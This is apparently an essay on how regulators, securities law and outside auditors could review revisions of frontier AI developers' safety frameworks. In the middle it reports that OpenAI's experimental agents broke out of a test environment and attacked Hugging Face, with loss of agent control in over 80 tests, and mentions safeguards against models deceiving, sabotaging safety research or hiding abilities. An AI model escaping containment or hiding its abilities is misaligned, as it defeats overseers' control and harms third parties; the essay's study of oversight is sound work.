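Companies that keep their models on their own servers retain much more control. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and it can lift the pause at any time. But restricting access only prevents future misuse. It works well against a fraud that needs the model every day, but poorly when someone has already obtained the instructions for a weapon.

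Competitors can also make a release harder to reverse. Fortune reported that under its 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If one company released such a model by mistake and another followed, withdrawing the first model would not remove the second.

### Why penalties work better for paperwork than for catastrophes

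Shavell's work sets a limit on how far any penalty can deter, because no firm can lose more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, one of the topics of Shavell's *liability for accidents* (2008). If *q* is the chance that a firm has to pay for a harm *H*, and *A* is everything it owns, the share of the expected harm that it bears is:

share = *q* × min(*A*, *H*) ÷ *H*

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay for any harm it causes. If an accident causes $10 million of harm, the company's expected payment is half of that. If a catastrophe causes $1 trillion of harm, the expected payment is only 5 per cent, because the company can't pay more than it is worth. Its financial incentive to prevent a catastrophe is therefore small relative to the harm, though its managers may care about things other than money.

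Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) showed that neither liability nor regulation alone achieves the right level of care. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability is too weak when firms can avoid being sued or cannot pay. He concluded that society generally does best to use both. AI frameworks should therefore combine later review and penalties with some requirements that apply in advance, at least for the worst risks.

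Penalties are more promising for enforcing the review process. A regulator can fine a developer before any catastrophe occurs if it fails to log a decision or file a revision, and the fine need not exceed what the company can pay. Some existing AI laws provide for such penalties. But regulators can't withdraw delegated authority from AI developers, as the FAA did at Boeing, because they have not delegated any. Developers wrote their first frameworks without asking for permission.

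### Revisions that need notice first

Two of the premises hold for AI frameworks, with limits. Developers know the most about their models, and they can reverse most decisions about a model that stays on their servers. Detection happens, but slowly, and sanctions are weakest for the most serious harms. The other two fail because most published revisions are substantive, and revisions change the baseline a reviewer would use.

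Coglianese and Lazer list considerations that favour involving the regulator early, and two of them apply here. The criteria for a good plan are unclear, and firms have a strong incentive to obscure what they know. The main consideration against early involvement is cost. One of the American rules on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites, so regulators could not approve every plan in advance. Canada had more resources for the task and approved fish processors' plans in advance when the United States did not. The three leading AI companies together made eleven revisions in three years, so cost is hardly an obstacle to advance approval.

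Full prior approval would still be a mistake for most revisions, since no regulator yet has agreed criteria for granting it. Notice before the revision takes effect is a more modest requirement, and it needn't cover everything. A workable test is whether any model, released or in development, would face a weaker requirement under the new wording. That would catch revisions that:

- raise a capability threshold, or interpret it more narrowly;
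- remove a category of risk, a required safeguard or a promise to pause;
- let the developer test less often or less thoroughly;
- reduce the number of people who can see the evidence.

The test is based on an edit's effect, so a developer could not settle the matter by calling the edit minor. Anthropic's footnote on insiders and OpenAI's change to its release rule would both have required advance notice. Anthropic could have given its trust new powers at once, and any developer could tighten a safeguard without waiting, because delaying an improvement would be perverse.

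Releasing the weights of a highly capable model should require notice even if the firm doesn't revise its framework, because the firm can do permanent damage by deciding that the existing wording permits the release.

Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It asks outside reviewers of its risk reports, one of which ran to 186 pages, to comment within 30 days, so 30 days should be ample time to review a few changed paragraphs. Waiting 30 days is a noticeable delay when new models appear about every ten weeks, but a developer could give notice while it was still testing the model.

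A duty to give notice of revisions would encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks that they never need to revise, much as a nuclear firm with a less detailed safety analysis report can approve more of its own changes. Developers would then make more of their important decisions by interpreting the existing text, so a log of interpretations matters as much as notice of revisions.

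## Legal duties to file revisions of AI safety policies

By late 2026, California law required large AI developers to publish changes to their safety frameworks. A similar law in New York was weeks from taking effect, and several leading developers had signed a European Union code with a comparable duty. All three let a developer change its framework before explaining the change, so none gave outsiders advance notice of a weaker safeguard.

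### California's 30-day rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it, and the state can penalise it for failing to comply. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and how the company will update the framework itself. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Each company therefore writes its own rules.

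Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company must decide for itself whether a change is material. This change determination is much like screening at a nuclear plant, except that the plant keeps a record of why a change screened out. A company that considers an edit immaterial has no duty under SB 53 to publish it, justify it or record why it considered the edit immaterial.

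The 30 days start when the company makes the change, and outsiders may have no way to check that date. If a company raises a threshold on March 1, releases a model under the new threshold on March 10 and publishes the revision on March 31, it has met the deadline, even though the model was out for three weeks before the public learned of the change. The act doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

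A second duty partly closes this gap. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A careful reader could notice if the assessments no longer matched the published framework. The report resembles a periodic change summary but is better timed, because it comes with each new model. However, the company need not say which version of the framework it applied or list what has changed since the last release.

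Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act does not require them to keep the analysis behind a revision or to leave old versions of the framework online. Companies must also review their frameworks every year, but they need not publish anything if the review leads to no change.

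No state office receives the revisions. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. From 2027 it must publish a yearly report on the incidents. The act doesn't assign anyone to read the frameworks, so a revision could go unread, like the change summaries that nuclear plants send to the NRC. In practice, journalists and campaign groups have been reading the frameworks.

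SB 53 creates no routine inspections. The state Attorney General can investigate, and investigated OpenAI in 2026, but first needs a reason, which employees may provide. The act protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report their company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the act. An engineer who knew that managers had quietly loosened a threshold could report it, whereas an outsider could not learn of the change from the company's website.

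Only the Attorney General can sue under the act, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company covered takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A penalty that small would do little to discourage a company from releasing a profitable model early, under the deterrence condition described earlier.

The penalty covers late or missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, and failure to follow the company's own framework. A company has a defence to a charge of making a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The act gives no such defence to a company that breaks its framework through an honest misreading, though the court would presumably consider the company's honesty when judging how serious the violation was.

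### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's law in many respects.

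New York's duty to report revisions is almost identical to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish material modifications, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements, and Davis Polk notes that it reserves civil enforcement for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law apparently also follows California in requiring developers to keep unredacted text for five years.

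The main difference between New York's RAISE Act and the Californian law is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can make rules under the act. It could perhaps use that power to define "material" or to require developers to send it marked-up revisions, which would address two gaps the Californian law leaves. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it is more used to examining companies' records than California's emergency services office is.

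### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from those models. Safety frameworks come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice; the Act doesn't mention them. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

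A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* notes that a signatory must develop, implement and update a framework and report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must include a changelog with each update, giving a version number, a date, and an account of how and why the framework changed. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it.

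These duties are stricter than California's. They apply to any update, so the company doesn't first have to decide whether a change is material, and the regulator sees the text that the company would redact for the public. The public may see less than in California, though, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

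The Code also requires a record similar to the one required by 50.59. A signatory must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessments so that it can show them to the AI Office on request, but it may wait for a request before compiling them in one place. A file compiled after the request has the same weakness as a nuclear evaluation written after the part is installed. At least once a year, the signatory must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, including any instances in which it did not.

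The Commission has had strong powers to back the Code since August 2, 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about eleven days' revenue, while the maximum fine in California is less than one day's. The Commission can impose these fines for breaking the Act or for obstructing or misleading its investigations. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, but a signatory that broke it would find it harder to show that it had complied with the Act.

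None of the three systems reproduces all four elements of nuclear oversight:

| Law | Record | Summary | Sample | Enforcement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unredacted text for five years | Justification within 30 days of a material change; a report with each new model | None, though the Attorney General can investigate | Up to $1 million per violation | No record of changes judged immaterial |
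| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Apparently as in California | Justification within 30 days of a material change | None yet; a new office can make rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same, unless the office fills it |
| EU Code and AI Act | Key decisions, available on request | Changelog and unredacted text to the AI Office within five business days | No routine sample; the Commission can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No fixed time for writing decisions down |

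Sampling is the part of after-the-fact review that the AI laws provide for least. Nuclear inspectors visit on a schedule and choose which decisions to review, including some that nobody has complained about. Under the AI laws, an official would normally start from a complaint, an incident or a suspicious document. That is a reasonable way to find bad conduct that is already visible, but not a wrong judgement that looks routine from outside.

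### Federal law and proposed amendments

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the California duty. Lawmakers circulated at least two drafts in 2026 that would do this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government stop a release. Neither draft seems to have become law by early December.

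The Senate draft would replace after-the-fact disclosure with a requirement that is stronger, at least as written. If Congress passed only the part that overrides state laws, developers could lose their main US duty to publish revisions without gaining a federal one.

The federal government is also fighting state AI laws in court. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January memo, set up a team to do this. The department has since joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Its announcement objected that laws like Colorado's force models "to produce false results or promote ideological bias". That objection would be hard to make against SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their own policies and follow them.

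Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, now wanted California to strengthen it. One expert suggested that the company might be trying both to prevent a catastrophe and to hinder smaller competitors.

The request came a month after OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The act's definitions may explain this, since losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured. Property damage counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than $1 billion.

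### Anthropic's version 3.0 as a test case

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, has sections on industry recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The revision is "material" under any reasonable reading of the term.

California's 30-day rule may not have applied to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the Californian law, and the company treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. A company can therefore rewrite its best-known safety policy without changing the document that the state can enforce. Version 3.0 is still a useful test because it shows what a company publishes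 when it explains a large revision with some care.

If the rule did apply, Anthropic had until March 26. It published the policy and announced its reasons on the day the policy took effect. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a fuller personal account the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

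Anthropic's explanation would surely satisfy a law that asks only for "a justification". A record like the one in 50.59 would have answered different questions:

| Change | Anthropic's reason | What a 50.59-style record would add |
|---|---|---|
| The promise to pause became narrower | If careful developers pause alone, careless ones set the pace | Whether any model in training was likely to trigger the old promise, and when |
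| "A strong argument" replaced lists of required controls for future models | The lists had proved too rigid | Which of the listed controls were not yet in place, and why the new approach protects as well |
| The most demanding safeguards became recommendations for the industry | Anthropic can't commit to following them alone | Which ones it still planned to adopt, and how much risk remains without the others |

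The right-hand column concerns particular models on a particular date. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 19 days before the new policy took effect, after conceding that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for AI research. A 50.59-style record would have to state whether the next model was likely to cross that threshold, and what the old policy would then have required. There is no evidence that the prospect of crossing the threshold prompted the rewrite, and Anthropic gave serious public reasons for it. The published documents don't rule it out, but a dated record written before the rewrite might have settled the question.

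An entry for the first row could be short. It could quote the old and new wording, name each model in development, give the staff's estimate of when each model would reach the next capability level, and list the safeguards that would not be ready by then. The company could keep the entry confidential and let a reviewer read it later, as nuclear plants do.

Anthropic's central argument is a prediction about competitors, and such an engineering record could not show whether a pause by one company would make the world safer. It would show whether the revision weakened a requirement for a real model, but a reviewer would have to judge whether that was acceptable without agreed criteria.

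### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex without revising its safety framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, soon accused it of violating that framework. The complaint was probably the first public test of SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks, and it depended on how OpenAI interpreted the wording of its own.

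OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

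OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

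The dispute therefore involves two separate decisions:

| How the clause reads | If the model lacks long-range autonomy | If the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk alone requires the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| High cyber risk and autonomy together require them | No breach | Breach |

OpenAI complied only if it was right about both the documents' wording and the model's autonomy, and critics disputed both. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

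That last criticism is the strongest. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own framework while preparing a release has an obvious interest in the reading that allows it. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower reading from the start. If so, a note dated before it tested this model would have been good evidence of that. A clarification published with the model is much weaker evidence, although publishing it was better than saying nothing.

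It is also unclear whether the clarification was a "material modification". It left the framework's wording unchanged, but some readers learned from it that a safeguard applied to fewer models than they had thought, which has the same practical effect as an edit. SB 53 has no category for interpretations, so a company can avoid the duty to justify a revision by describing the change as an explanation of what the framework always meant.

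The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, ten months after the release, no public finding on the complaint seems to have followed. This silence is not evidence that OpenAI was right, because the office would have no duty to announce that it had found no breach or that it had never examined the complaint.

### Missing risk tiers, and a lawsuit under older laws

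The Midas Project made another complaint in September, this time about OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had written for legal purposes. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra included no tiers.

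OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework. But the Midas Project says the framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so the older document could not make up for what was missing.

This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see whether a safety report lists a tier. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them at all. If it assigned them, its transparency reports may have been incomplete. If it didn't, it would have broken the framework itself. A reviewer with access to the company's records could quickly find out which happened.

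California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice had announced at the end of September, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that the state had demanded information from the company. The front page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

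The older laws have some advantages for the state. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies Bonta wants, including court orders to stop the alleged practices and the surrender of profits from them. SB 53 provides only for a penalty. But the unfair competition claim carries just $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. Breaking SB 53 might also count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law, in which case the state could use the two laws together.

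The investigation also shows that officials can obtain information missing from public documents. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has yet examined these allegations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem found at every major lab, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

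If the state's figures are right, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the incidents. But the subpoena came only after a high-profile attack on another company. SB 53 does not give officials a regular opportunity to ask such questions about a developer that has stayed out of the news.

### Waivers from a company's code of ethics

For more than twenty years, American securities law has required companies to report changes to an internal policy. It also requires them to report decisions to set the policy aside, which the AI laws do not cover. In 1999 the board of the energy company Enron set aside its code of conduct so that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The deals helped hide the company's debts until it collapsed in 2001. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)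 to make companies disclose such decisions quickly.

Listed companies report important events on Form 8-K. Item 5.05 of the form covers the code of ethics for a company's chief executive and its most senior finance and accounting officers. If the company amends a relevant part of the code, it must disclose the date and nature of the amendment within four business days, unless the amendment is technical or administrative. A company doesn't have to adopt a code, but it must explain why if it has none.

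The company must also disclose a waiver, which is its approval of a material departure from the code. It must describe what it allowed and name the person who received the waiver. The same duty covers an implicit waiver, which occurs when the company fails to act within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of a material departure.

A company may post these disclosures on its website if it has announced in advance that it will. It must then leave them up for at least 12 months and keep the information for five years. If it uses the form instead, the disclosure goes into a public archive that the company does not control. Morphic, a drug developer, briefly described its code in one such filing, warned that the description was incomplete, and attached the full code as an exhibit. A similar archive would help readers of AI frameworks, because a developer that publishes old versions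 on its own website could remove them.

A rule about waivers would fill a gap in SB 53, which penalises a company for departing from its framework but doesn't require it to report the departure. Under an equivalent of Item 5.05, a developer that knowingly released a model without a required safeguard would have four business days to disclose this. The rule would also cover an accidental failure if an executive knew about it and the company did nothing for too long. It could therefore apply to the missing filters that Anthropic discovered in 2026, but not to the eleven months before anyone noticed they were missing.

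### The waivers that companies did not disclose

In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), an article in the Virginia Law Review, Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller studied how well the rule worked. Undisclosed waivers don't appear in company filings, so Rodrigues and Stegemoller looked at related-party transactions, such as buying services from a firm owned by a director. Listed companies must report these transactions in their annual filings, and many codes of ethics restrict them. They compared the reported transactions with the companies' codes and disclosed waivers.

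"Placebo Ethics" found that companies hardly ever disclosed waivers of their ethics codes, even when they had taken part in transactions that seemed to need one. Some companies had written their codes so that the transaction required no waiver. Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller, who wrote the paper, called this disclosure arbitrage. A company could avoid the prompt and embarrassing announcement of a waiver, and report the same deal months later in an annual document where it attracted less attention. The paper's title reflects their view that the rule reassured investors without giving them much information.

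The study can't show that every missing waiver was a violation. A board may have reviewed a transaction under a procedure that its code allowed, leaving no departure to waive. This possibility is also the rule's main weakness, because the company writes the code, decides what it permits, and decides whether it has departed from it.

OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.3-Codex fits the same pattern. If the framework required the safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI had not departed from it and would have had no waiver to report. Even a company that adopted this narrower reading in good faith would have disclosed nothing. A waiver rule for AI frameworks would therefore have to cover interpretations that remove a safeguard from a model, or companies could comply fully while telling the public very little.

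Rodrigues and Stegemoller's method is also useful for AI. They could find missing waivers only because companies had to report the underlying transactions separately. The Midas Project used a similar method when it compared OpenAI's framework with the safety reports for its models. Such comparisons work best when the framework makes specific promises and the other document is hard to leave incomplete. A law could help by requiring developers to state in each model's report whether they met each of the framework's commitments.

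### What securities filings could add

Item 5.05 doesn't apply to AI safety frameworks, even at listed companies such as Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. These companies would report revisions under SEC rules only if the SEC wrote a new item or they chose to report them as other important events. A developer with no publicly traded securities would normally have no such filings to make.

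The main benefit of requiring developers to file revisions with the SEC would be liability for false statements. Both the SEC and investors can take action against a company that misleads investors, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The company could also owe much more. If the truth about its safeguards cut a $100 billion developer's value by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $1 billion, or 1,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company would pay less than the full loss, because normally only those who bought shares between the false statement and its correction could claim. Even so, the risk would make its lawyers read statements about safeguards much more carefully.

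Securities law is of limited use for safety because it deals almost entirely with losses in share value, which SB 53 explicitly excludes from the damage it counts. A fact is material under securities law if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Weakening a safeguard to speed up a release might please investors while increasing the danger to everyone else. The company might conclude that it had nothing to disclose, or it might disclose the change truthfully and see its share price rise.

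Vague promises are also difficult to enforce. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The judges regarded the code as a statement of aspirations, so his breaking it did not make it false. Courts might treat an AI framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards the same way. A promise to run a particular test before each release is more definite, and a company that falsely claimed to have run the test would have a weaker defence.

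This gives a developer's lawyers another reason to prefer general wording. SB 53 already gives them one, because it penalises breaches of a framework whose content it leaves to the company. Both kinds of law would work better if they required some minimum content, such as a named threshold for each serious risk and a date by which developers must test for it. Neither law provides for on-site inspections to check whether the tests took place.

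## External auditors as reviewers of AI policy revisions

California's law gives no official the job of reading AI developers' revised safety frameworks, so private auditors may end up doing much of that work. An external auditor works outside both the firm and the government, checks the firm's conduct against a stated standard, and reports the result. Six large AI companies have agreed to hire one by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Audits in other fields have failed badly when the audited firm chose the auditor or controlled the evidence, and most plans for AI audits leave at least one of those powers with the developer.

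### Three different jobs

An auditor can check whether a company followed its policy, whether a revision weakened the policy, or whether the policy is adequate. For example, Anthropic's 2024 revision extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. To check compliance, an auditor would compare the dates of Anthropic's assessments with the interval in force. To check the revision, the auditor would compare the two intervals and report that this requirement had become weaker. To judge whether six months is adequate, the auditor would have to estimate how much more dangerous a model can become in that time and decide how much risk is acceptable.

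| Job | What the auditor compares | Is there a fixed standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The company's conduct with the policy in force when it began testing the model | Yes, where the wording is specific |
| Comparison of versions | The new text with the old one | Yes for each clause, but not for the revision as a whole |
| Adequacy | The policy with the risk | No |

Policy versions are harder to compare when a revision loosens one requirement and tightens another. When Anthropic replaced its lists of required controls for future models with "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, an auditor could have listed the controls that were no longer required and named the models that would have needed them. Whether the argument protects people as well as the controls did is a question of adequacy, which comparing the texts cannot settle. An auditor should therefore report the changes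 clause by clause rather than calculate a net effect.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) separate compliance from adequacy in much the same way. They warn that a commitment can be so vague that almost any conduct satisfies it, which reduces the review to box-ticking. One remedy is to translate each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark as met or not met. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, these might include a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each new model. However, if the company writes the controls, it can settle every ambiguity in its own favour, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor should at least have to approve the controls.

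A good compliance result is also weak evidence of safety. At San Onofre, inspectors checked whether Edison was allowed to approve its own steam generators, but the error that led the generators to fail was in the design calculations. An AI developer could likewise comply fully with a policy that would not prevent a disaster, and the public would hear that it had passed its safety audit.

### What an auditor would need to see

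An auditor who sees only the published documents can do little more than a careful journalist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information", including governance records, training processes and staff interviews.

For policy revisions, the most useful record would be a register of determinations, the log of decisions suggested earlier. It should cover skipped assessments, interpretations of unclear clauses, and unpublished edits to the framework or test instructions. Because the company would write the register, the auditor would also have to look for omissions, for example by picking some training runs, releases and document changes from the company's other records and checking whether each has an entry. The NRC now suggests a similar comparison to its inspectors.

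Internal drafts can reveal reasons that the company left out of its public justification. If the first draft of a looser threshold is dated two days after a model exceeded the old one, the auditor has reason to ask whether the test result prompted the revision, though the timing alone would not prove it.

Interviews help because staff may not apply a policy as written. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not reported to senior managers. But employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or expect to gain from a successful release. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview and speak to them without managers present. Even then, pressure like that on Boeing's unit members could affect the answers.

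The auditor also needs some freedom to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors with access to non-public information usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. However, staff may be more candid if the findings stay private. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its peer reviews confidential for its members, although a plant may announce that a review took place. Confidentiality may help the plant improve, but it gives outsiders almost no assurance. As a reasonable compromise, the auditor could write a public summary from which the company could remove secrets but not conclusions. The auditor could object publicly if the cuts made the summary misleading.

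### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required certain highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

The rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off those that filed false reports, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

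For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system for two years. The other 240 stayed in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
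| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees an audit |
| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight in practice | Independent engineers measured again at a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year, depending on accuracy |

The engineers made these back-checks without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also visited plants in the old system so the researchers could compare the accuracy of the two groups of auditors.

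Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Pollution readings reported under the old system were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and those reported under the new system were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than under the old.

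Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's audits under each system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

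Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments themselves helped. They also argue that the changes support one another, since a plant could bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and a lenient auditor would still attract customers if plants could choose their own auditors.

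It is uncertain how well the audit reforms tested in Gujarat would transfer to AI policies. Back-checks, in which a second engineer measures the same chimney, would be less reliable for judging the strength of an argument, because two honest auditors may disagree. They would work best for compliance and comparison, where a second auditor could read the same file and answer the same narrow question. Random assignment of auditors would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few firms could audit a leading AI developer, and losing one client might cost any of them much of its income.

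### Facebook's privacy assessments

A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, lists due dates in 2013, 2015 and 2017. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor.

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' privacy, The Star (2018) reported. But according to EPIC, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, improperly collected Facebook users' data from 2014 to 2016. Facebook eventually put the number of users affected at up to 87 million. CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* noted that Facebook executives had learned of the misuse in December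 2015, ten months into the period PwC assessed.

The public version of the assessment is heavily redacted and does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC about one of the largest misuses of Facebook data. If it did not, PwC relied too much on its client for information. If it did, the assessment could apparently treat that misuse as compatible with effective controls. In either case PwC may have been honest, unlike many of the auditors in Gujarat, so paying it from a central fund might not have helped.

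The Daily Herald reported that companies under such orders hired their own assessors and sometimes also set the criteria. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

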